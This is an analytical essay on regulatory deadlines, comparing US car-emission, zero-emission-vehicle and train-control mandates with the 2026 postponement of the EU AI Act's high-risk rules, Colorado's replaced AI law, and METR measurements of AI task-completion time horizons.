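On 31 December 1970, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) and carbon monoxide by 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year. It also ordered a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides from 1971 levels by 1976. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) translated these cuts into limits of 0.41, 3.4 and 0.4 grams per mile. According to the National Research Council, it was not clear in 1970 how anyone would achieve the cuts. Edmund Muskie, the law's chief sponsor in the Senate, said that industry might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

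Congress provided one way out, and the dispute over it ended up in court. The D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, describes how it worked. From January 1972, a manufacturer could apply for a single one-year suspension of the 1975 limits, and the head of the EPA had 60 days to decide. He could grant it only if he found all of the following:

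- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health.
- The company had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The company had shown that the technology would not be available in time.
- A separate study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, had not indicated that the technology was available.

Five companies applied in the spring of 1972. The EPA gathered test results from about 500 cars. It also subpoenaed eight other carmakers and the firms that made catalysts. This was sensible because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is trying and failing or holding back. Only one car met the limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles for which the limits had to hold.

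William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, nevertheless refused all five applications on 12 May. He argued that the companies could probably comply by 1975, based on this projection:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

Catalysts wear out, so one would expect a deterioration factor above 1, and the National Academy used 2.5. Ruckelshaus arrived at about 0.8 for Ford's cars, which implied that their exhaust would get cleaner with age. The choice of factor could decide whether a car passed. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would be rated at 0.24 with the EPA's factor and pass comfortably, but at 0.75 with the Academy's and fail badly. The court complained that Ruckelshaus never explained why Ford's catalysts should not deteriorate.

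The judges agreed with the EPA that it could rely on a prediction and did not have to wait for finished technology. The companies had to produce data showing that they could not comply. Once they did, the EPA had to show that its method of prediction was reliable, and the judges had serious doubts about that method.

The court also compared the harm each possible mistake could do. Suspending the limits needlessly would make the air only slightly dirtier, by the Academy's estimate, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. Wrongly refusing to suspend them could disrupt an industry that, by the court's count, supported about one in seven American jobs. George Allen, an EPA official, had reached the opposite conclusion because he thought the agency could correct a wrongful refusal later by relaxing the limits, but couldn't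 take back a suspension once companies had relied on it.

The court's answer to Allen, that relaxing a limit late hurts the company that prepared best, is probably the most useful part of the ruling for anyone writing a deadline today. Ford had concentrated on the type of catalyst that the EPA considered most effective, while General Motors (GM) had relied mainly on another. If GM failed in 1974, the EPA would probably relax the limits to a level GM could reach. Ford would then have tooled up to build cars that drove worse than GM's, even though the law no longer required it. An AI developer that paid for expensive safeguards ahead of a deadline would be in Ford's position if the deadline moved in the final months.

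After the court sent the case back, Ruckelshaus issued a new ruling on 11 April, the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). He gave the industry one more year to meet the full limits but set strict interim limits for 1975. According to Time, he outraged both sides about equally. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader called the decision a "capitulation", and GM's chairman said he was "dismayed".

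In hindsight, much of the pressure on carmakers to adopt new technology came from the interim limits. No new American car had a catalytic converter in 1974, but 81% had an oxidising catalyst in 1975. This type of converter passes the exhaust over small amounts of platinum and similar metals to burn off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Lead in petrol ruins the catalyst, a problem carmakers could not have solved themselves, so the EPA also required low-lead petrol to be generally available by July 1974.

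The full cuts took much longer. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report that in amendments passed in 1977, Congress postponed the 90% cut in hydrocarbons until 1980 and the cut in carbon monoxide until 1981. It also postponed the nitrogen oxide limit until 1981 and loosened it to 1.0 gram per mile, a cut of roughly 75%. Carmakers met the nitrogen oxide limit largely with a new three-way catalyst, which controls all three pollutants but needs electronic control of the fuel mixture.

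The Academy's reassuring estimate covered a delay of one year, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a delay of five or six. Emissions still fell dramatically in the long term. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues) finds that new American vehicles emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than when national standards began in 1967. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) concludes from patents from 1970 to 1998 that the rules caused innovation. American carmakers also became more innovative relative to foreign ones. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but the industry would probably not have filed so many if it had only waited for relief from the rules.

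### Did the threat have to be credible?

Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, studied why the 1970 law worked as well as it did. GM and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment. Chrysler may not have, because it did not believe the government would enforce the law, according to a summary of their work in *Innovation for a Low Carbon Economy* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008). Chrysler had reason to doubt enforcement, because Congress had left the EPA few options and the main sanction was to refuse to certify a company's cars for sale. The appeals court wrote that the EPA would "undoubtedly never" use this power to shut the industry down.

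Airbags can be compared with catalysts because the same companies faced both requirements in the same years. In 1970 the federal road safety regulator ordered automatic crash protection, in practice airbags, for front seats by July 1973. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, point out that airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. They attribute the difference to politics and procedure, and reject the idea that airbags were simply more complex or expensive than catalysts. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso summarise an earlier version of the argument, in which the important difference was who could grant a delay. The safety regulator could postpone its own dates, whereas the EPA needed an Act of Congress for any delay beyond the first year, so carmakers found the EPA harder to fight.

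The limits on the EPA's discretion therefore made a delay harder to get. They also made the threat harder to believe, because the agency had no moderate penalty to use. Lee and colleagues raise a different objection, that Gerard and Lave too easily assume carmakers had suitable technology in both cases, when a working prototype can still be far from a system that suppliers and carmakers can produce together.

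The rules also differed in how reliably compliance could be measured. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court accepted that the safety regulator could force new technology, but sent the airbag rule back because the regulator had specified the crash-test dummy so loosely that a company could pass with one dummy and fail with another.

### California's electric cars

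In September 1990, the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, required the largest carmakers to sell cars with no tailpipe emissions of conventional pollutants, which in practice meant battery cars. The board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* gives the quotas as 2% of a manufacturer's cars from 1998 to 2000, 5% in 2001 and 2002, and 10% from 2003. The board reviewed the programme every two years, according to Collantes in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, so carmakers could regularly argue that batteries weren't ready.

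In December 1995, an independent panel of battery experts appointed by the board reported that advanced batteries would not be commercially available before about 2000 or 2001. In March 1996, the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% requirement for 2003.

In return, the seven largest carmakers signed agreements to continue battery research and to put a specified number of cars with advanced batteries on the road as demonstrations. They also agreed to make up for the lost emission cuts through a national programme of cleaner petrol cars or something equivalent. That programme began in the northeastern states with 1999 models and went nationwide in 2001. It was voluntary, and carmakers joined partly because the EPA promised them stable rules.

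The 10% requirement did not last either. *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) records that in 1998 the board began to give partial credit for extremely clean cars that still had engines. In 2001 the board halved the requirement for 2003 to 2% of sales because batteries were still expensive and limited in performance, according to WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001), but carmakers considered even that too much.

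Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) suggests that California's mandate may have prompted GM's EV1, an electric car that the company leased to drivers in the late 1990s. GM's prototype also influenced the mandate, since the company had shown it in January 1990, months before the board acted. When batteries disappointed, the board turned to hybrids to reduce emissions. Researchers' verdicts on the episode still range from policy failure to the start of a revolution in clean cars. The second verdict is hard to test because nobody knows how batteries would have developed without the mandate.

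The 1996 retreat should have had little effect on air quality, since the carmakers had promised to offset the added pollution. The delay did more harm, because engineers and drivers got far less experience with electric cars than they would have under the original schedule, and California made no serious new push for them until 2012.

Advocates of electric cars accused manufacturers of suppressing promising technology to discourage regulation, Puller notes. *The fit and misfit of technological capability responses to vehicle emission regulation* offers a less sinister explanation: carmakers readily accepted rules they could meet by improving their existing engines, and resisted zero-emission rules because electric cars lay outside their expertise. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. A regulator can fine a company that is hiding a good battery, but fines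 won't produce one if nobody has it, since "it is not possible to force invention", as Gerard and Lave write in a line quoted by Kohler and colleagues.

### Automatic braking on the railways

Positive train control slows or stops a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, asked the railway regulator to study whether it was feasible, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*. The safety board has counted more than 150 crashes since 1969 that the system could have prevented, the Daily Herald reported. In September 2008, a commuter train hit a freight train head-on near Los Angeles and killed 25 people. Later that year, Congress required the system by 31 December 2015 on main lines with passenger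 trains or certain hazardous freight.

Little new technology was needed, but 41 railways had to make their equipment work together. A locomotive from one company often runs on another's track, so its on-board computer has to process the other company's signals. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the work involved "almost every aspect of railroads' operations". Installation was more complex than Congress had expected, according to Insurance Journal's *Administration Says Railroads Have Met Safety Technology Deadline* (2020).

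In 2015 Congress moved the date to the end of 2018. It also allowed a further extension to the end of 2020, but this time only for railways that met a list of criteria in the law. The U.S. Department of Transportation explains that these railways could use the extra time only for "certain non-hardware, operational aspects", so the equipment had to be in place by the end of 2018 and the last two years were for getting it to work. The regulator had to approve a request from any railway that met the criteria, but had no power to grant more time after 2020.

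This is a better design than a simple postponement because each railway knew in advance what it had to finish, and one that was behind could not get relief just because others were behind too. The final date worked much like a long-stop date. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final date, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. It had also certified each railway's system.

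In December 2017, after the deadline had been extended, a passenger train in Washington state entered a curve far too fast and derailed, killing three people. Preventing that type of accident is one of the system's main purposes. Keeping the 2015 deadline would not necessarily have saved them, because an order could not have made unprepared railways ready. Requiring more progress before 2015 might have helped more than refusing to extend the deadline.

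### What went with success

The dates compare as follows, with airbags added because they are the closest thing to a control group:

| Requirement | Adopted | First date | What happened | Years from adoption to full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons cut by 90% | 1970 | 1975 | In force from 1980 | 10 |
| Carbon monoxide cut by 90% | 1970 | 1975 | In force from 1981 | 11 |
| Nitrogen oxides cut by 90% | 1970 | 1976 | Weaker limit from 1981 | Original limit dropped in 1977 |
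| Zero-emission cars at 10% of sales | 1990 | 2003 | Cut to 2% in 2001 | Not reached as planned |
| Positive train control | 2008 | 2015 | Complete in December 2020 | 12 |
| Airbags or equivalent in front seats | 1970 | 1973 | Repeated delays | Nearly 20 |

Even the successes took ten to twelve years. That was tolerable partly because what the laws measured didn't change. A gram of carbon monoxide did as much harm in 1981 as in 1970, and a train that ran a red signal was as dangerous in 2020 as in 2008. People were harmed and killed because of the delays, but the rules did not become outdated. AI evaluations are still closer to the crash-test dummy of 1972 than to the exhaust test, so a five-year delay would do more damage in AI. But stable measurement clearly isn't enough. California's mandate required cars with no exhaust, which is very easy to check, and it still failed to meet its own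 goals.

Whether engineers could already see a way to comply separates the cases better. By the spring of 1972, three years before the first deadline, carmakers and their suppliers were testing catalysts and similar devices on hundreds of cars. The railways knew what train control had to do and roughly how to build it. California had electric cars but no battery that would make ordinary drivers want one. An AI law could contain requirements of both kinds. A duty to let accredited outsiders run an agreed set of tests resembles train control, where most of the difficulty is organisational. A duty to prove that a model is not deceiving its testers looks more like the battery, because researchers don't know how to do it reliably and setting a date won't give them a method.

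The evidence on penalties is mixed. It was hard to believe that the EPA would impose its main sanction, but two of the three big carmakers still invested. This fits Kleit's model, in which moderate doubt about getting relief is enough to make carmakers invest. It also suggests that a smaller penalty, which officials would be willing to use, might have led Chrysler to invest too. The EU's charge per gram is such a penalty.

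Extensions coincided with success when officials based them on evidence and kept a demanding requirement in place. California's board also had evidence, arguably better than the EPA's, but it demanded less of carmakers in the following year. In 1973 Ruckelshaus paired his extension with limits strict enough to put catalysts on most new cars within two years. Congress gave the railways until 2020 only if they installed their hardware by 2018. California's carmakers had to run demonstrations and clean up their petrol cars, but for five years they had no sales requirement for electric ones. A near-term obligation may matter more than how firm the distant date is, as the pattern of European electric car sales also suggests.

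The three cases are limited evidence. All are American, two concern the same industry, and they are included because people wrote a great deal about them. Rules that failed quietly leave fewer court rulings and dissertations, so a list of well-known cases probably makes technology forcing look better than it is. The favourable conditions also tend to occur together. When engineers can see a solution, officials find it easier to define a test and threaten a penalty, so three cases can't show which condition led to the result. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a report from an American think tank, lists twelve conditions that influence the outcome. With that many conditions, almost any explanation will fit three cases. More examples would help, and researchers often cite the replacement of ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol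 as another success.

A rule can survive missing its first date, as the exhaust limits and train control both did. The cases also count against the belief that a date will produce a technology if lawmakers are strict enough. ITIF advises regulators to check, before they set a goal, whether conditions outside their control favour innovation. California's board fixed its percentages first and asked its battery experts for an assessment five years later.

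## Why were the first binding dates for AI rules postponed?

The EU also set dates for AI before companies had the means to meet them. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gave companies two years to meet requirements for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. Technical standards explaining how to meet those requirements were due in April 2025, but the standards bodies had published none by July 2026. An amendment postponing the requirements by 16 months took effect on 27 July, six days before they were due to apply.

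### Which dates held

The AI Act bans a few practices, but most of its detailed requirements concern high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Annex I lists older EU product safety laws, which cover goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system that is a safety component of one of these products is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety check. Parliament and the Council added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models during the negotiations.

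Each set of rules has its own starting date. The calendar below draws on the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), which the service updated in October 2026:

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models, governance, most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most remaining rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
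| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| A test environment ("sandbox") in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The bans started on time, probably because a company can usually obey a ban with little preparation, by not selling the product. The 2026 amendment also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. These applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. Providers of general image generators have more to do because they need adequate safeguards against such uses, but they don't need a certificate.

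The date for general-purpose models was not postponed, which is more surprising because these models have no harmonised standards either. As of October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, and was pointing developers to a code of practice instead. Only the Commission enforces these rules, so they could start without 27 governments setting up authorities first. For general-purpose models, but not for high-risk systems, the law also provided a year in which the rules applied but the Commission couldn't fine developers for breaking them.

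### Who was late

Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, which the law states in general terms. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn a requirement like robustness into steps that an engineer can follow and an auditor can check. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply.

In May 2023, more than a year before the law was final, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission gave them until August, and they missed that one too. They published the first standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. Under the first deadline, companies would have had about 16 months to apply the standards before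 August 2026, but none had been published by then.

Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argues that the member states' delays mattered even more than the missing standards, which are the only cause many accounts give. Standards are voluntary, and a company can show compliance in other ways. But the law can't work without national authorities to enforce it, and these were not fully in place when the Commission proposed the delay. The rules for general-purpose AI support part of this argument, because they have applied since August 2025 without standards.

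Companies that want to comply also depend on national authorities. Some systems, such as certain tools for identifying people by their faces, may need an assessment by an independent testing organisation, which the law calls a notified body. A company can write its own documentation without a standard, but it can't do this assessment itself. Only bodies designated under the AI Act may do it, and governments were late in setting up the system for designating them.

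The rules on governance have applied since 2 August 2025, so governments were already behind on their own duties. Some also wanted more time. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which contains written comments from 21 member states, records that Germany had suggested extending the deadline for settling national supervision. Ireland wanted negotiators to consider either this extension or a pause before the Commission could act against late governments.

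The Commission was behind too. In November 2025, less than nine months before the high-risk rules were due to apply, it listed a dozen sets of guidelines it was still preparing, including guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

With the 2035 car target, politicians acted on a forecast that the date would come too early. For the AI Act, much of what companies needed, including standards and testing bodies, was still missing a few months before the date. Public authorities and standards bodies had caused the shortage, but companies would have faced the fines. A stricter date for companies would not have produced the standards or testing bodies any sooner.

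### The Commission's conditional start

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. ("Omnibus" is EU jargon for a law that changes many provisions at once.) It would have replaced the fixed dates for high-risk systems with a conditional start. The Commission would first have to adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would then apply six months later to Annex III systems and twelve months later to Annex I systems. Each group also had a long-stop date:

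Annex III start = the earlier of (decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

Annex I start = the earlier of (decision + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

A few possible decision dates show how this would have worked:

| Date of the Commission's decision | Annex III rules apply | Annex I rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
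| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to Annex III systems, because the long-stop date would have come first. For Annex I systems, the cutoff was 2 August 2027. The condition could therefore bring the rules forward from the long-stop dates but not delay them further. The rules would apply in December 2027 even if the standards were still missing.

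The draft didn't specify which supporting measures the Commission had to find in place, or how many. They "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself) and guidelines. On a literal reading, the Commission could have written guidelines, judged them adequate itself, and started the six months without any finished standards.

The Commission published no impact assessment. It called the amendments technical and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. This is hard to accept for the start date, because legislators chose an obvious alternative four months later. A staff paper estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs, but that figure covers much more than the delay.

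The proposal would postpone the rules only if Parliament and the Council passed it before the original date of 2 August 2026. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's guide, told clients that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would make its decision. It recommended that they continue preparing for the high-risk rules. A careful company therefore had to plan for August 2026, December 2027 and an unknown date in between.

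### Why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates

Cyprus, which then held the Council's presidency, had already replaced the condition with fixed dates in the draft it sent to governments in February 2026. Denmark welcomed the "definitive deadlines", and Ireland preferred "fixed predictable timeline extensions" because they gave everyone legal certainty, according to comments the Council collected. Finland wanted companies and public bodies to know well before August whether the old date still applied, and it opposed adding new bans to the package because debating them would take time.

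The Council settled its position on 13 March. Five days later, two parliamentary committees voted for the same dates by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason and quotes Arba Kokalari, one of the two members in charge of the file, as wanting "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules". The full Parliament agreed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. This majority was far larger than any the 2035 car target received.

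Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change to both institutions' concern that the Commission's draft left it uncertain when the rules would take effect.

Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the latest dates allowed under the Commission's proposal. They deleted the mechanism that might have brought those dates forward. This gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start if the standards were ready sooner.

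The Annex III rules could have protected the public from late January 2027, about ten months earlier than they now will, if the Commission had adopted its decision on the day the amendment took effect. Only one standard had been published by October 2026, so a decision that early was unlikely unless the Commission was willing to rely on guidelines. A start a few months earlier than the fixed date was more plausible. But six months' notice is not much time to bring a hiring system into line with requirements on data, documentation and oversight, and companies would have had to prepare as if the notice might come at any time. Fixed dates were a reasonable choice, mainly because the condition for an earlier start was so loose and could bring the rules forward by so little.

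Negotiators still nearly ran out of time. They failed to reach a deal in April and agreed in early May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council approved it on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, instead of the usual twenty, because 2 August was so close.

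The late change was hardest on companies that had prepared. The American judges saw the same risk for Ford in 1973. A company that followed William Fry's advice spent the first half of 2026 preparing for rules that its competitors could ignore for another 16 months. The work may still be useful, but the company did it earlier than necessary and without standards to guide it.

In recital 40, Parliament and the Council attribute the delay to the late arrival of standards, specifications, guidance and national authorities, and say that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are in place in time to avoid further delays. A recital is not binding, and the Commission faces no penalty if it fails. Some of the binding deadlines for guidance are rather late. Denmark had asked for the guidance on high-risk rules at least six months before those rules apply, but the Commission has until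 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III date, to publish guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after selling them.

The amendment includes a stopgap for the shortage of testing bodies. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies already approved under older product laws can, under certain conditions, also assess high-risk AI in those products. This period ends in January 2028, before the Annex I rules start to apply in August 2028, so the stopgap can help only manufacturers that seek an assessment early. Those that apply later will still face a shortage unless enough bodies have obtained full approval by then.

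The new date could therefore also be too early. The Commission's proposal treated six months as enough time between the standards and guidance being ready and the Annex III rules starting. By that measure, they need to be ready by the start of June 2027. If they are not, the pressure for another delay will return. The first delay took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At the same speed, a second would have to be proposed by about the end of March 2027 to take effect in time, before anyone could know whether the standards would be ready by June.

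By Kleit's reasoning, companies will prepare less for the next date because the EU granted relief in 2026, by a huge majority. But the EU kept the date for developers of general-purpose models.

### Systems launched before the date

For some products, the postponement lasts much longer than 16 months. Article 111(2) gives a grace period to high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules apply. The rules apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. The original law already contained a grace period, but the amendment moved the cut-off to match the new dates. Recital 39 of the amendment also clarifies that the grace period covers a whole type and model. Once a company has lawfully sold or put into service one unit, it can go on selling others "without any additional obligations, requirements or the need for additional certification".

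The delay can permanently exempt any high-risk system launched between August 2026 and December 2027, as long as its design stays the same. Suppose a company first sells a program for screening job applicants on 1 December 2027. It can still sell that program to thousands of employers in 2031 without meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, while a competitor that launches an equivalent program a day later must meet all of them before selling it. Under the original calendar, even a program launched in March 2027 would have had to comply from the start.

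The car rule has no equivalent of the AI Act's grace period, since it applies regardless of when a manufacturer launched a model. If it had one, a manufacturer could launch a petrol model in December 2034 and sell it for as long as buyers wanted it, without the emissions counting against its target.

The same amendment set final dates for other products. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial if the systems were on the market before August 2026. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. Only high-risk systems for private customers can stay outside the rules indefinitely.

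There are decent reasons for some grace period. Without one, companies would have to withdraw or recertify all their current products on the same day, when testing bodies are scarce. Exempting whole models rather than individual units also avoids giving two identical medical scanners a different legal status because one left the warehouse a week later. But these reasons don't justify leaving the exemption for private customers without an end date.

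On paper, the grace period clearly rewards launching early. How strong the incentive is depends on how long a company can leave its design alone. The control system of a lift may stay the same for years, so the exemption could be worth a lot to its manufacturer. But the provider of a hiring program built on someone else's general-purpose model will probably want to switch to a better model within a year or two, and may have to if the developer retires the old one. If the switch counts as a significant change, the exemption ends. That depends on how regulators interpret the term, and in November 2025 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on "substantial modification", a closely related term.

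The exemption may influence buyers too. Article 111(2) covers all "operators", which include companies that use a system as well as those that sell it. An employer that buys an older program therefore avoids its own duties under the high-risk rules. Cautious employers may still prefer a compliant product because they remain liable under discrimination and data protection law, but others will see an older system as a way to reduce paperwork.

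The worst effect could be to discourage safety improvements. A provider that discovers a serious weakness in 2028 may find that fixing it properly requires a redesign, which would bring the whole system under the rules, while a smaller patch would keep it exempt. The first cut-off is almost a year away, so it is too early to know whether companies will rush out products or freeze designs to avoid the rules, but the law gives them a motive to do both.

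Legislators could have avoided much of this by keeping August 2026 as the start date and delaying only the fines, as the original law had done for general-purpose models. Systems launched after that date would have been subject to the rules from the beginning, even if companies had some time to finish their paperwork. This would not have helped providers that needed a certificate from a testing body that didn't exist, so their systems would still have needed an exception.

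### Did the delay fix anything?

Vera Lúcia Raposo, writing in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, but she also criticizes the amendment postponing them, which she writes "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". She thinks the Act's problems are mostly in its design. The same standards are supposed to work in healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that makes sense in one field may be almost meaningless in another. Few testing bodies are qualified to check a product under several EU laws at once. A start-up that can't tell which assessment it needs will still be unable to tell in December 2027.

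Raposo is probably too pessimistic about what more time can achieve. The standards bodies published their first standard within three months of the amendment, and some of the missing pieces only need longer. Her argument is stronger for problems that a delay can't fix. If standards for all sectors are a bad idea, finishing them will not make them useful. She also argues that complicated rules favour companies with the lawyers and money to deal with them, a point that people who want stricter rules could accept.

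The Good Lobby (2026), a civil-society group, likewise worries that the rules have become too complicated to work as intended. It suggests that the amendment, which was presented as a simplification, may have made this worse. A paper from Jean Monnet Saar criticised the proposal for making piecemeal changes to a law the EU had not yet fully implemented. According to the paper, even scholars who had studied the field for years found the changes hard to interpret.

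The amendment also changed the content of the law, although the European Commission had said in its proposal that the changes would not affect which AI systems the Act regulates or what it requires of them. In the final text, legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI features that only assist the user, improve performance or add convenience. They also took machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

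Some of these changes may well be sensible. A car-seat heater doesn't become dangerous because it uses AI. But once legislators opened the law to change a date, companies and governments could ask for other changes, and they got some of them. The urgency may have helped them, because anyone who opposed a change risked letting the August deadline pass without a deal.

### Colorado postponed its law, then replaced it

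Colorado went further and replaced its law before it took effect. In May 2024 the state adopted one of the first broad AI laws in the United States, aimed at high-risk systems that affect decisions about consumers. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* records that the law was due to take effect in February 2026, that the state postponed it to 30 June 2026, and that the law drew heavy criticism from industry and a challenge in federal court. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the new date, Governor Jared Polis signed a law repealing and replacing it.

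The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the replacement. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the compliance date in *A view from DC* (2026), and noted that the original law never took effect.

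The new date may also be too early for some companies. The state's Department of Law published a second draft of the detailed rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, so companies will get the final version shortly before they have to follow it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. If that was impossible, he wanted either a grace period without enforcement or staged dates, starting with the most important duties, such as human review of decisions.

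The department has so far offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general later and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. The objection is fair, even though the Chamber has an obvious interest in delay. A state that wants to enforce its rules leniently at first can write that into them, with an end date, as the EU did when it gave developers of general-purpose models a year without fines.

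## How far does AI move while a law is being made and phased in?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act reached its general date of application in August 2026, about 63 months later. Its first rules for high-risk systems are due to start in December 2027, about 79 months after the proposal. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, while legislators were still negotiating.

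The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, from unacceptable to limited, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The model behind ChatGPT didn't fit this scheme well. People can use the same model to write poems, rank job applicants or look for holes in a company's network, and its developer can't know in advance which they will do. So Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models. They were lucky with the timing, because if ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the law would already have been in force. The EU would then have had to amend it, and even the hurried 2026 amendment took more than eight months.

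### How METR measures progress

Comparing that calendar with the pace of AI requires a measure of what models can do. The best-known is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt the same task six times. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

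log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs to do the task. More capable models have a higher α, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes how hard the work is for a person, not how long an agent takes, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

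From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports new measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The best recent models can finish tasks that would take a person several working days.

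### What two years amount to

Converting a doubling time into growth over a given period takes one line:

growth = 2^(months elapsed / doubling time in months)

Two years contain 6.7 doublings of 3.6 months, so horizons would grow about a hundredfold. At seven months per doubling, they would grow about elevenfold. The same sum for several stretches of the AI Act's history gives:

| Stretch of time | Months | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling |
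|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the 2026 amendment | 8 | 2× | 5× |
| Postponement of the Annex III rules | 16 | 5× | 22× |
| Entry into force to general application | 24 | 11× | 100× |
| Proposal to entry into force | 39 | 48× | 1,800× |

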